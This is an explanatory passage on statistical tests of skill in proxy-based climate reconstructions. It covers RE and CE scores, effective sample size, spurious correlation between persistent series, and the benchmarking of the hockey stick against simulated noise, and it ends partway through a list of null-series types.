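# Testing whether a time-series reconstruction has real predictive skill

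## What predictive skill is and how a holdout measures it

A reconstruction estimates a quantity for years in which nobody measured it, using other series that reach further back and that, for some physical reason, ought to vary with it. The best-known reconstructions are of temperature. Thermometer records good enough to give an average for the Northern Hemisphere begin around 1850, but trees, corals, ice sheets and lake beds have been forming rings and layers for far longer, and the width or chemistry of those layers depends partly on how warm the year was. Climatologists have used these natural records, called proxies, to reconstruct hemispheric temperature for the last thousand years and more. The most famous of these reconstructions is the "hockey stick" that Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in 1998 and 1999, a curve with a long, fairly flat shaft and a steep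 rise in the twentieth century.

A later review, *Beyond the hockey stick*, counts dozens of independent studies that reach similar conclusions. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show how well any particular model predicts temperature from proxies. Testing that requires comparing the model's predictions with measured temperatures, which exist only for the instrumental period, the years with thermometers.

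*Statistical Background* (2006), a chapter of the National Research Council's report on temperature reconstructions, describes the usual procedure. The analyst splits the instrumental period in two and fits a regression on one part, the calibration period, to relate the proxies to the target, the series to be reconstructed. The analyst then puts the proxy values for the other part, the withheld years, into the fitted equation and compares the predictions with the thermometer readings. If they match well enough, the analyst uses the same equation to estimate temperatures from proxy values for years such as 1750 or 1200. A run of consecutive withheld years is called a holdout block (climatologists often say "validation" or "verification" period).

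This rests on two assumptions, linearity and stationarity. Linearity means the expected temperature is a straight-line function of the proxies. Stationarity means this relationship is the same in the calibration period, in the holdout and in the distant past. Temperature itself can drift by any amount, as long as its relationship to the proxies doesn't change.

Researchers withhold some years from the fitting because a fitted equation nearly always looks better on the data used to fit it. Wahl and Ammann (2007), in *Robustness of the Mann, Bradley, Hughes reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere surface temperatures*, re-ran the 1998 hockey stick reconstruction and compared the two periods. With the proxies that reach back to 1400, the squared correlation between reconstructed and measured temperature was 0.41 in the calibration period and 0.02 in the withheld years. With the much fuller set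 available after 1820, it was 0.76 and 0.19. Wahl and Ammann suspect that some of the drop comes from sparse thermometer data rather than from the model, since the temperature average for the withheld years used 219 grid cells, against 1,082 for the calibration period.

### Scoring the predictions

The simplest score is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error over the holdout years. It is in degrees, and the Council's chapter suggests using it directly as the standard error of the reconstruction. But an RMSE of 0.2 degrees is impressive if temperatures varied by a whole degree during the block, and worthless if they hardly changed.

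Skill puts the error in proportion. It is the improvement in prediction error over a stated reference forecast, usually on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the reference. For squared errors that gives one minus the ratio of the model's error to the reference's error. Climatologists use two versions. With y for the measured temperature, ŷ for the prediction, and both sums running over the holdout years, they are

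RE = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − calibration mean)²

CE = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − holdout mean)²

RE stands for reduction of error and CE for coefficient of efficiency. Either can fall far below zero. RE uses the calibration mean as its reference forecast, which someone could really have made because that mean is known before anyone looks at the holdout. CE uses the holdout mean, which is not known in advance, so it is a harder test and can never exceed RE.

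RE and CE can differ greatly. Suppose temperatures average 0 in the calibration period and 0.5 in the holdout, where their standard deviation is 0.2. A model that predicts 0.5 for every holdout year has a mean squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. Predicting the calibration mean instead gives a mean squared error of 0.04 + 0.5² = 0.29, so RE is 1 − 0.04/0.29, or about 0.86. CE is 0 because its baseline, the holdout mean, is also 0.5. The model gets the average level right but contains no information about which holdout years were warmer or colder.

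Bürger (2007), in *On the verification of climate reconstructions*, gives the general relation. Let Δ be the shift in mean between the two periods, divided by the standard deviation within the holdout. The error of the calibration-mean forecast is then (1 + Δ²) times the error of the holdout-mean forecast, and it follows that

RE = (CE + Δ²) / (1 + Δ²).

In the example Δ is 2.5, but a shift of only one standard deviation gives an RE of 0.5 when CE is 0.

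(A warning for anyone comparing papers. McIntyre and McKitrick (2011), in their *Discussion of* a paper on the 2008 temperature data, write RE with the ratio of the two RMSEs, where the definition above has the ratio of squared errors. On their formula the example scores about 0.63. Models scored on the same block keep the same order either way, but the numbers are not interchangeable.)

Wahl and Ammann think a reconstruction deserves credit for getting a shift in mean level right. The hockey stick dispute was about the average warmth of the early fifteenth century rather than single years. A model that captures the change in mean but misses the year-to-year variation will have a CE near zero, and they argue that rejecting it for that reason would waste useful information. They therefore count a positive RE as success and set aside the CE values, which were negative for most of their proxy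 sets (−0.22 for the set reaching 1400).

Bürger answers that a single change in level is a sample of one. To show how little it takes to get a positive RE, Bürger fitted a straight line to hemispheric temperature over 1917–1980, with the calendar year as the only predictor, and used it to "predict" 1854–1916. The line slopes upwards, so it gives colder values for the earlier years, which were in fact colder. RE was 0.56 and CE was −0.70. No one would use that line to estimate temperatures in 1400, because it keeps getting colder the further back it goes.

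Wahl and Ammann seem right about which timescale matters for the fifteenth century, but it's hard to see how RE on one early block can settle anything at that timescale when the calendar scores 0.56. The Council's chapter also leans towards CE, and interprets a high RE with a low CE as a sign that the model captured the change in mean but not the variations within the block. It sensibly adds that a reconstruction with a poor CE gets wide error bars, which are good enough for some questions.

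Correlation, the score most people would try first, ignores whether a reconstruction matches the level of the observations or the size of their swings. One of the Council's made-up reconstructions has a squared correlation of 1 but a CE of −18.9.

### Persistence and effective sample size

Calendar years did so well because hemispheric temperature changes slowly. Autocorrelation, or persistence, is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. Lag-one autocorrelation is the correlation between each year's value and the previous year's. It is well above zero in most climate records because warm years tend to follow warm years.

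The simplest model of this is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

x(t) = φ · x(t − 1) + ε(t),

where ε(t) is fresh random noise, independent from year to year. If φ is between 0 and 1, each value keeps a fraction φ of the previous one, and the correlation between values k years apart is φ to the power k. At φ = 0.6 almost nothing remains after five years (0.08). At φ = 0.9 the correlation over five years is still 0.59. There are two limiting cases. With φ = 0 the series is white noise, with no memory at all. With φ = 1 it is a random walk, the running total of all past noise, which has no fixed mean to return to and wanders further the longer it runs. Brownian motion is the continuous-time version.

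Persistence makes a record shorter than it looks. A hundred and forty-nine annual values that each resemble their neighbours hold less information than 149 independent ones, and the effective sample size says how much less: it is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. The idea goes back to the statistician Maurice Bartlett in 1935. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance*, give the general formula for a correlation between two series of length n. One multiplies the two autocorrelations at each lag, adds the products up over all lags (each with a weight that shrinks as the lag approaches n), and divides n by the total. For two AR(1) series with coefficients φx and φy, the product at lag k is (φxφy) to the power k. That is a geometric series, and for a long record the result is

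effective n = n (1 − φxφy) / (1 + φxφy).

With n = 149 and both coefficients at 0.6, the effective sample size is about 70. With both at 0.9, it is about 16. When the effective sample is smaller, a correlation must be larger to stand out from chance. Under the usual normal approximation, 149 independent pairs of values will give a correlation beyond ±0.16 by chance about one time in twenty. That threshold rises to ±0.23 for 70 pairs and ±0.50 for 16.

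The formula depends only on the product of the two coefficients. If either series is white noise, the correlation test keeps its full effective sample size, however persistent the other series is. The effective sample size shrinks when both target and predictor are persistent. The formula is also specific to correlations. For estimating the mean of a single AR(1) series, the factor is (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), which at φ = 0.6 leaves about 37 effective years out of 149.

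This formula is still in everyday use, and climpred, a software package for checking climate forecasts, gives it in exactly this form on its documentation page *Effective sample size*. The formula holds only under conditions that Bretherton and colleagues (1999) spell out in *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field*. The autocorrelation has to die away well within the length of the record, which rules out a random walk. The user also has to estimate φ from the same short series. Adding up raw sample autocorrelations introduces a lot of noise, while fitting an AR(1) model first gives a steadier estimate that will be wrong if the series isn't AR(1).

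### The 2008 temperature data

Much of the argument about testing reconstructions has used one collection of data. Mann, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations*, assembled 1,209 proxy series from tree rings, corals, ice cores, cave deposits, lake and marine sediments and historical documents. All of them reach back to at least 1800, but only 460 reach 1600, 177 reach 1400 and 59 reach the year 1000. A test on the full collection therefore uses many more proxies than are available for earlier centuries.

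In *A Statistical Analysis of Multiple Temperature Proxies*, the statisticians McShane and Wyner (2011) took this collection as given and tested how well it predicts the thermometer record. They used 1,138 of the 1,209 proxies, leaving out 71 series that other researchers had already calibrated to European temperatures. Their target was the annual mean land temperature of the Northern Hemisphere from 1850 to 1998 (149 years). They stopped at 1998 because only 103 of the 1,209 proxies have a value for 1999.

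Both the target and the proxies are persistent. The target's lag-one autocorrelation is nearly 0.6, and a third of the proxies have a lag-one autocorrelation of at least 0.5. By the AR(1) formula, the effective sample size for comparing a proxy in that third with the target is at most about 80 years. This figure is rough because McShane and Wyner found dependence in the temperature series out to a lag of four years that an AR(1) process would not produce.

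A second difficulty, which would exist even without persistence, is that there are nearly eight times as many predictors as years. Once there are about as many linearly independent predictors as observations, some combination of them fits the calibration data perfectly, whatever the predictors are. Beyond that point, infinitely many combinations do so. Ordinary least squares cannot choose among them, and their estimates for years outside the calibration period can differ greatly. A close fit in the calibration period is therefore no evidence of skill.

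The number of predictors has to be reduced, and one option is to screen them. Mann and colleagues ran some of their reconstructions on only those proxies that correlate with local temperature, and 484 passed when the screening used all of 1850–1995. But as McShane and Wyner point out, if screening uses every year of the thermometer record, no holdout chosen afterward is really unseen.

McShane and Wyner instead gave all 1,138 series to the Lasso, a regression method that chooses coefficients to minimise

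Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σ|β|,

the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients β. The penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, so a handful of proxies end up doing the work. The constant λ sets how harsh it is, and McShane and Wyner picked it by cross-validation, which means repeatedly leaving out part of the calibration years and keeping the value that predicted the left-out part best.

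### A p-value by simulation

The t-statistics and F-statistics of ordinary regression can't be trusted when there are more predictors than years and both the predictors and the temperature series are persistent. A holdout RMSE avoids some of these problems but is hard to interpret by itself. We also need to know what RMSE the same procedure would produce from predictors that contain no information about temperature, and the direct way to find out is to generate such predictors and run the procedure on them.

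McShane and Wyner withheld a block of 30 consecutive years, fitted the Lasso to the proxies on the other 119, and recorded the RMSE on the withheld block. They then replaced the 1,138 proxies with 1,138 null series, which are random series generated independently of the target, and repeated the same steps, including the choice of λ. Doing this many times with new null series gives a distribution of RMSEs for predictors unrelated to the target. The p-value is the share of those runs with a lower RMSE than the real proxies, so 3 runs in 100 would give 0.03. McIntyre and McKitrick describe the same comparison using RE, where the reconstruction's score must exceed the 95th or 99th percentile of the simulated scores.

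The null series must have every advantage that the real ones had. An analyst who tunes λ for the proxies and then uses the same value for the random series is testing the tuning along with the proxies.

A small p-value means that null series of that kind rarely score as well as the proxies did. A large p-value is harder to interpret, because the proxies may contain no signal or the test may have too little power, meaning too small a chance of detecting a real relationship. In both cases, the p-value depends heavily on how the null series are generated. The 1998 hockey stick had a reported RE of 0.51, and Bürger found published 1% thresholds for it as far apart as 0 and 0.59.

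## Why unrelated persistent series appear to be related

Two unrelated series can correlate strongly if both change slowly. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, gave the classic example. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate both fell, with a correlation of 0.95 over the 46 years. If the yearly pairs were independent draws from an uncorrelated population, correlations would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√46, or 0.147. The observed value is more than six standard deviations from zero, and Yule put the odds against it at many millions to one.

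It's always possible to think up a common cause. Yule imagined an enthusiast who credits both declines to the progress of science. Yule himself thought the correlation was a fluke that would all but disappear in a much longer record. But the calculated odds against such a fluke were too long to be right, so he re-examined the assumptions behind the formula. One is that this year's value doesn't depend on last year's, which is plainly false for a death rate that drifts downwards for decades.

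Yule took random numbers from shuffled playing cards (Ventosa-Santaulària 2009, *Spurious Regression*) and added them up one by one, so that each term was the total so far. In samples of ten terms from such a series, if the first term is one unit above the sample's average, the last term is on average 0.58 below it, with a steady descent in between. With the original random numbers, the other nine terms are each about 0.11 below, in no particular order. Samples from a summed series therefore tend to slope up or down. Two sloping samples correlate positively if they slope the same way and negatively if they don't, whether or not anything connects them. Yule found that correlations between the raw numbers stayed near zero, while those between summed series were often large. When he summed the numbers twice, correlations near +1 or −1 were the most common.

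### Why a longer record doesn't help

Yule's summed series is a random walk. Each year's value adds one new shock to the sum of all the earlier ones, so the shock of year 10 is part of every value from year 10 onwards. The values in years s and t, where s is the earlier year, share the first s shocks, and the correlation between them is √(s/t). For years 100 and 149, that is 0.82.

Yule's hope for longer records is justified for stationary series. Ernst, Viens and Yan (2025) point out in *Tests of independence for pairs of paths of non-stationary Gaussian processes* that the correlation between two AR(1) series settles on its true value as the record lengthens, while the correlation between two independent Brownian motions has the same distribution at every length. Plotted at the same size, long and short random walks look alike, with a few broad swings taking up much of the record. The formula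 for effective sample size in the previous section hints at this, since it falls to zero when both coefficients are 1.

Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017) solved an open mathematical problem in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* by deriving the variance of these correlations. For two independent Wiener processes (Brownian motions), the correlation has mean zero and variance 0.2405, so its standard deviation is about 0.49. For 149 independent pairs of values, the standard deviation is 0.08. A correlation of 0.16, which just passes the usual 5% test, is only a third of a standard deviation from zero if the series are random walks. When Ernst and colleagues simulated pairs of walks with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of the correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. McShane and Wyner's earlier histogram of correlations between walks of 149 steps, the length of their temperature record, was also very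 wide.

### Spurious regression

Economists ran into the same problem with regressions. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, had noticed published equations with an excellent fit and strongly autocorrelated residuals, and suspected that many of them described no real relationship. They generated two independent random walks of 50 values each, regressed one on the other, and repeated this 100 times. The average t-statistic, ignoring its sign, was 4.5, when it should have been 0.8. The reported standard errors were too small by a factor of about 5.6, so a t-statistic would have to reach 11.2 rather than 2 to be significant at the 5% level.

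They then tried up to five unrelated predictors at once, first using the levels of the walks and then their year-to-year changes. A valid test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis of no relationship about 5 times in 100.

| Unrelated predictors | False rejections, levels | Average adjusted R², levels | False rejections, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
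| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

Extending the record beyond fifty values makes the test worse. Phillips (1985), in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, proved that the t-statistic for two independent random walks has no limiting distribution and grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of observations. Four times as much data therefore roughly doubles the t-statistic, and with enough data almost any two walks will appear "significantly" related. R² tends to a random value that differs from one pair of walks to the next, rather than to zero. The estimated slope also continues to vary as much as ever between pairs, while its ordinary least squares standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

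The Durbin-Watson statistic can warn that an apparent relationship is spurious. It is about 2 when a regression's residuals are uncorrelated and close to 0 when each residual resembles the one before. It averaged 0.32 in Granger and Newbold's regressions on a single random walk, and Phillips proved that it goes to zero in such regressions as the record lengthens. Granger and Newbold thought an equation with a very low value must be mis-specified, however high its R².

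### Other measures of association, and shuffling

Pearson's correlation is a crude measure, and distance correlation might be expected to cope better with persistent series. The population value of distance correlation is zero only when two variables are independent, so it picks up curved relationships as well as straight ones. To compute it, one lists the distances between every pair of values in each series, centres the two tables of distances, and measures how well they match. The result lies between 0 and 1.

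Distance correlation is also misleading for independent random walks. In *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Zhu and Xie (2026) simulated 2,000 pairs of walks at each of seven lengths. The average distance correlation was 0.51 for walks of 50 steps and 0.50 for walks of 5,000, while the average for the shocks that make up the walks fell from 0.24 to 0.025. Part of the explanation is that the typical distance between two values in any random walk grows with the square root of the time between them. Distance correlation compares the table of these distances for one walk with the table for the other. Both tables contain the same pattern, so they match to some extent even though the walks are independent. Rank correlations have a similar problem. In *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, Xie and Zhu (2026) calculated that as the walks get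 longer, the standard deviation approaches 0.47 for Spearman's coefficient and 0.33 for Kendall's.

A permutation test, which many analysts who distrust textbook formulas would use, can make two unrelated random walks appear related. The test keeps one series as it is, shuffles the years of the other, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times to see how unusual the original value was. It doesn't assume any particular shape for the distributions, but it does assume that every ordering of the years is equally likely when the two series are unrelated. This is false for a random walk, which takes decades to get from its lowest values to its highest, while a shuffled walk jumps between them from one year to the next. The test therefore compares a pair of smooth series with pairs in which one is smooth and the other jagged. Because jagged series rarely match smooth ones, a chance match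 between two random walks looks more unusual than it is.

Zhu and Xie make this exact with a short argument. Let T be the squared distance covariance (the numerator of the squared distance correlation), and let a and b be the average distances within the two series. Over all possible shuffles, the average of the statistic is ab/(n − 1). A quantity that can't be negative exceeds c times its own average at most a fraction 1/c of the time, and therefore

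p ≤ ab / ((n − 1) T).

For independent random walks, the ratio ab/T does not grow with n, so as n increases the p-value falls towards zero and the probability that the test rejects independence approaches one. In simulations, the permutation test, run at the 5% level, rejected independence for 94% of independent pairs at 100 steps and for all 300 pairs at both 500 and 2,000 steps. It rejected about 5% of pairs when applied to the shocks instead of the walks, which is the correct rate at that level.

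Ordinary shuffling destroys persistence, so a small p-value from it may show only that both original series are persistent, which the analyst probably already knew. Xie and Zhu show that bootstraps that resample single observations fail for the same reason. Methods that preserve persistence while breaking the link between the series avoid this problem and are covered later, with other ways of making null series.

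### Stationary series and noisy targets

Temperature is not obviously a random walk. If it and an unrelated proxy were both AR(1) series with coefficients near 0.6, spurious correlation would be only a modest problem, judging by the thresholds in the previous section. Granger and Newbold calculate when the problem becomes much worse. Once the variance of the correlation exceeds 1/3, its distribution can no longer have a single peak at zero. With 20 observations, this happens when both coefficients exceed 0.86. With 149 observations, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.98.

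But lag-one autocorrelation can be a poor guide to how much slow variation a series contains. Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2002), in *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*, studied stock returns, which are hardly persistent. They treated each return as the sum of an unobserved expected return, which may drift slowly, and a large amount of unpredictable noise. They then generated a predictor independent of both, regressed the returns on it, and repeated this 10,000 times for each setting.

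Suppose the expected return accounts for 10% of the variance of returns, and both it and the predictor have an autocorrelation of 0.98. The lag-one autocorrelation of the returns is then only about 0.1, which most people would ignore. Yet with 824 months of data, a t-statistic must reach 3.6, rather than the usual 2, to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold is higher because the product of the returns' and the predictor's autocorrelations starts at about 0.1 but takes years to die away. Summed over all lags in the general formula for effective sample size, it reduces the 824 months to the equivalent of roughly 140 independent ones. If the expected return has no persistence, the usual threshold is about right, even with a highly persistent predictor.

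A temperature record that combines year-to-year weather with slow drift would have the same structure, and an AR(1) model fitted to its lag-one autocorrelation would understate the risk. McShane and Wyner found dependence out to four years in the hemispheric record, which suggests that this is a real possibility but doesn't show how large the slow drift is.

Noise also hides the residual autocorrelation that would otherwise warn of a spurious regression. Even in extreme settings, Ferson and colleagues rarely saw residual autocorrelations above 0.5, and they doubt that the Durbin-Watson statistic would catch many spurious regressions of this kind.

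They then re-examined 13 predictors from well-known studies, including dividend yields, interest rates and book-to-market ratios. Seven of the 17 t-statistics and R² values that passed the conventional test failed once the thresholds allowed for persistence.

Searching for the best predictor makes this problem worse. Another set of simulations modelled an analyst who tries several unrelated predictors and keeps the one with the highest R². With 824 months of data, an expected return whose autocorrelation was 0.95, and candidates whose autocorrelations were centred on the same value, the threshold for the t-statistic was 2.6 for a single candidate, 3.7 for the best of five and 4.0 for the best of ten. When returns were pure noise, the threshold reached 3.6 only when the search covered 100 candidates. Persistence and searching reinforce each other because the most persistent candidates are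 the most likely to produce a high R² by chance, so a search tends to select them.

According to Ferson and colleagues, all the published relationships could be spurious if researchers had collectively tried just ten predictors. That conclusion depends on how persistent expected returns are and how much of the variance in returns they explain. Both figures are assumptions, because nobody can observe expected returns. Climate reconstruction can involve a much larger search, since a method like the Lasso can choose from more than a thousand proxies.

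### What the standard remedies can repair

The simplest remedy is differencing, which means analysing changes from one year to the next instead of levels. Differencing a random walk recovers its independent shocks. In the last column of the table above, false rejections fall to between 2% and 10%, about what 100 trials of a valid 5% test would produce. Granger and Newbold cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure for 1947–1962, in which the adjusted R² was 0.99 in levels but −0.03 in changes.

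Differencing works less well when the series isn't a pure random walk. For a random walk plus independent noise, which is closer to what an instrument or a tree would record, Granger and Newbold still found false rejection rates of 7% to 13% after differencing. Ernst, Viens and Yan add that for processes with long memory, whose correlations fade very slowly, the changes remain strongly correlated over time.

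For reconstructions, the larger drawback of differencing is lost statistical power. Suppose a proxy is the sum of a climate signal with variance 1 and φ = 0.9, and white noise that also has variance 1. The squared correlation between proxy and signal is 0.5. Differencing cuts the variance of the signal to 0.2 and doubles that of the noise to 2, which lowers the squared correlation to 0.09. A good proxy for slow changes would then look nearly useless. Zhu and Xie also note that testing changes is different from testing levels, and whether the fifteenth century was warm is a question about levels. Granger and Newbold didn't consider differencing a cure-all, and suggested fitting models to both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

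Cointegration is the important exception to the rule against regressing one random walk on another. Two random walks are cointegrated if some weighted combination of them is stationary, which happens when they share a wandering trend. Regression in levels then works very well, and Ventosa-Santaulària notes that the estimates approach their true values unusually fast. A common test is to run the regression and check whether the residuals still wander like a random walk. If they do, there is no evidence of a shared trend. A proxy that follows temperature over centuries should pass this test, provided that temperature itself behaves like a random walk. With 149 years of data it is hard to tell a random walk from a merely persistent series, and with more proxies than years the regression can fit the data exactly, leaving no residuals to test.

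A third approach keeps the levels and corrects the standard errors. The most popular correction, due to Whitney Newey and Kenneth West, estimates the autocorrelation from the data up to some number of lags. Ferson and colleagues used it throughout, so their threshold of 3.6 already includes the correction. Allowing more lags helped only in very long records. With 5,000 observations and 240 lags, the threshold fell to 2.23. With 66 observations, allowing up to 36 lags instead of 12 raised it from 2.9 to 4.8, because the estimated standard errors became so noisy. *A Convergent t-Statistic in Spurious Regressions* (Sun, 2004) proves that if the number of lags grows in proportion to the length of the record, the t-statistic converges to a proper limiting distribution instead of diverging.

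The analyst can also keep the ordinary correlation and change the threshold. Xie and Zhu recommend this for rank correlations, with a fixed threshold derived from Brownian motion. For Pearson's correlation, the threshold would be about 0.83, based on the simulation by Ernst and colleagues. That value is right for random walks but far too strict for series with φ = 0.6, so the analyst has to decide how persistent the series are before running the test.

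### Why a holdout is not enough

Climatologists have mostly relied on a holdout block to guard against spurious relationships. This protects against overfitting, but it is less effective against persistence. When the block starts the year after calibration ends, the target and the predictors all begin it close to their last calibration values, so the block is not an independent sample.

Suppose the target is a random walk whose yearly shocks have variance 1, with a calibration period of 119 years followed by a 30-year holdout. A forecast that repeats the last calibration value throughout the holdout has an expected squared error of 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and so on, averaging 15.5 over the 30 years. Forecasting the calibration mean instead gives an average of about 54.7, because by the end of calibration the walk has usually moved well away from its mean. RE is one minus the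 ratio of these errors, so the first forecast scores about 0.72 even though it uses only the target's last calibration value.

A regression on null series can gain part of this advantage. If it fits the target closely up to the boundary, its predictions start the holdout at about the right level. If the null series are also persistent, the predictions stay near that level for a while before drifting away. A steady trend through both periods would extend the advantage, as the calendar did when Bürger used it to "predict" nineteenth-century temperatures.

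CE is a better test here, because a constant forecast can never have a CE above zero, so getting the level right is not enough to make it positive. But an unrelated predictor can still do well by chance on both CE and correlation within the block. A thirty-year segment of two independent random walks is itself a pair of independent random walks, and their correlation varies about as widely as it does over the full record. A single unrelated predictor will move in the predicted direction half the time, and the squared correlation within the block will average about 0.24.

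How much of this applies to a real reconstruction depends on how persistent the series is and how long the block is. If the target were an AR(1) process with φ = 0.6, its starting anomaly would fade within a few years, so most of a 30-year block would be a fair test. At φ = 0.9, the anomaly would last much longer.

Data that arrive later are a safer test. Ferson and colleagues point out that the dividend yield became a popular predictor of stock returns in the 1980s and then failed in data after 1990. This test is hard to apply to reconstructions because most of the 2008 proxies end before 1999. The practical alternative is to compare the proxies with null series, as McShane and Wyner did.

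## The case that a reconstruction must beat persistent noise

Some statisticians and critics of the hockey stick argue that proxies demonstrate skill only if they predict withheld temperatures better than equally persistent random series. If the random series score as well, the proxies' score isn't evidence that they contain information about temperature. These critics don't consider it enough to beat less persistent noise, because the proxies might score higher through their persistence alone.

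### A higher threshold for the hockey stick

*Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance* (McIntyre and McKitrick, 2005) applied this standard to the part of the 1998 hockey stick that begins in 1400. Mann, Bradley and Hughes had compared its RE of 0.51 with simulations of AR(1) noise with φ = 0.2, where the 99% threshold was 0.0, so the score looked highly significant. McIntyre and McKitrick objected that real tree rings are more persistent than this noise and that the simulations left out an unusual step in the 1998 method.

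In that step, Mann, Bradley and Hughes condensed 70 North American tree-ring series by principal component analysis, which replaces many series with a few weighted combinations that capture as much of the variance as possible. The analysis normally starts by subtracting each series' average over the whole period, here 1400–1980, but the 1998 program subtracted the average for 1902–1980. If a series has a different level in the twentieth century than before, this leaves five centuries of its values far from zero, which inflates its variance and therefore its weight. Persistent noise often drifts to a new level by chance, so the program gives extra weight to noise series that look like hockey sticks.

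McIntyre and McKitrick measured the autocorrelation of all 70 series at every lag. They generated 70 trendless random series with the same autocorrelations, each 581 years long, and repeated this 10,000 times. They counted the leading component as a hockey stick if its 1902–1980 average was at least one standard deviation from its overall average. Ordinary centring produced a hockey stick in 15% of the simulations, and the 1998 centring produced one in over 99%.

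McIntyre and McKitrick next treated each simulated component as a proxy, regressing it against hemispheric temperature in the calibration period, using the fit to predict the temperatures of 1854–1901, and recording the RE. The 99th percentile of these RE values was 0.59 and the 95th was 0.54. The published RE of 0.51 was at about the 90th percentile. Their own attempt to reproduce the reconstruction had an RE of only 0.46, at the 80th percentile. Its squared correlation (0.02) and CE (−0.26) were also below the noise thresholds of 0.15 and 0.03, respectively.

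The formula that links RE to CE helps explain why the threshold is so high. Bürger puts the shift in mean temperature between these two periods at 1.2 standard deviations. With that shift, any prediction with a CE of 0 has an RE of 1.44/2.44, or 0.59. The best noise series therefore scored about as well as a forecast that gets only the average level of the holdout right. To beat them, a reconstruction needs a CE above roughly zero, though Wahl and Ammann would say that this is the wrong requirement.

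The simulated series behind the new threshold were more persistent than those behind the old one, and they also went through the 1998 centring. The 0.59 doesn't separate the two effects. But both belong in the benchmark for that reconstruction, because the real tree rings were persistent and had gone through the same program.

Huybers (2005), in *Comment on "Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance"*, found a different fault. McIntyre and McKitrick's simulated reconstructions had only about a quarter of the variance of measured temperature, because their code didn't rescale them to match it. A prediction that varies little avoids large errors, so the noise scored better than it should have. After adding the rescaling, Huybers got a threshold of 0.0, the same as in 1998.

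McIntyre and McKitrick (2005), in *Reply to comment by Huybers*, agreed that the threshold falls to about zero if one rescales a single simulated component. But the 1998 reconstruction used 22 predictors for this period, and the tree-ring component was only one of them. They therefore added 21 white-noise series to each simulated component, ran all 22 through the 1998 regression, and rescaled the result at the same stage as the newly released 1998 code. This gave a threshold of 0.54, just above the reported 0.51.

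The two sides never agreed on which simulation gave the right threshold. Wahl and Ammann cite Huybers as correcting the 2005 threshold. *The RE Benchmark of 0* (2008), a post on McIntyre's blog Climate Audit, replies that the 22-series simulation superseded Huybers's because it imitated the 1998 method more completely. Bürger ran Huybers's published code and got a threshold of 0.36 rather than 0.0. Bürger also noticed that the calendar year has an RE of 0.56, so it would pass as a significant predictor even with a threshold of 0.54.

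The 22-series version seems the closer imitation, although its 21 extra series had no persistence and the proxies they stood in for surely had some. Bürger wrote in 2007 that nobody had estimated a threshold with all 22 noise series modelled on the real proxies. Bürger built such a set, but scored it on randomly chosen years instead of an early block. On that test, the proxies beat the noise significantly under nearly all of 36 variants of the reconstruction method. When Bürger raised the estimated persistence of the noise by half, the proxies no longer beat it significantly under any variant. An error of that size is quite possible, since Bürger considers the available estimates of long-term persistence little more than rough guesses.

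### Two forecasts that use no proxies

McShane and Wyner asked the same question of the much larger 2008 collection, with more kinds of noise and many more holdout blocks. Climatologists had usually withheld only the beginning of the thermometer record, which is the coldest part and fairly flat, and the end, which is the warmest and rises steeply. McShane and Wyner worried that these two blocks favour any method that simply continues the level and slope at the edge of the calibration period. Everyone in the field also knows what the two blocks look like, which could have influenced how people chose and processed the proxies.

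They therefore used all 120 overlapping blocks of 30 consecutive years between 1850 and 1998. For each block, they fitted the Lasso to the other 119 years, which may include years both before and after the block, and recorded the RMSE on the block. They chose the penalty λ by five-fold cross-validation, dividing the 119 years into five parts and predicting each part from the other four. They repeated this ten times with different divisions.

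Before testing the proxies against noise, McShane and Wyner compared them with two forecasts that use only temperature. One repeated the calibration mean for all 30 years. The proxies beat it on 57% of the blocks, but their median error over all blocks was slightly larger. This is a weak result for 1,138 proxies. McShane and Wyner's explanation is that much of the year-to-year variation is apparently absent from the proxies, so a constant forecast that is somewhat biased can have smaller errors than a less biased forecast that varies more.

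The other was an ARMA model, which predicts a series from its own recent values and recent random shocks. They allowed up to five of each and chose among the models with the Akaike criterion, a standard measure that balances fit against the number of parameters. The ARMA model beat the proxies on 86% of the blocks.

Both percentages are less reliable than 120 trials would suggest, because neighbouring blocks share 29 of their 30 years and only four blocks fit into the record without overlapping. With so few separate blocks, a 57% success rate is hard to distinguish from a coin toss. The 86% is harder to dismiss, because the ARMA model beat or roughly matched the proxies throughout the record.

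An ARMA forecast settles on the calibration mean after a few years, so it is no use for reconstructing the year 1400. If a proxy reconstruction loses to one, that doesn't prove the proxies are useless over centuries. McShane and Wyner found these comparisons hard to interpret without a benchmark, so they repeated the whole procedure with null series.

### Five kinds of noise

McShane and Wyner generated five kinds of null series, which differed only in persistence:

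- white noise, with φ = 0;
- AR(1) noise with φ = 0.25, the average that Mann, Bradley and Hughes reported for their 1998 proxies;
- AR(1) noise with φ = 0.4, the average reported for the 2008 proxies;
- "empirical" AR(1) noise, in which each random series has the φ estimated from one of the real proxies;
- random walks, with φ = 1.

The difference between the third and fourth kinds matters a great deal. If every null series has φ = 0.4, none is as persistent as the most persistent third of the real proxies. The Lasso can concentrate on whichever series fit best, and the earlier simulations of stock returns showed that such a search tends to favour the most persistent candidates. A benchmark therefore has to match the spread of persistence among the proxies as well as the average.

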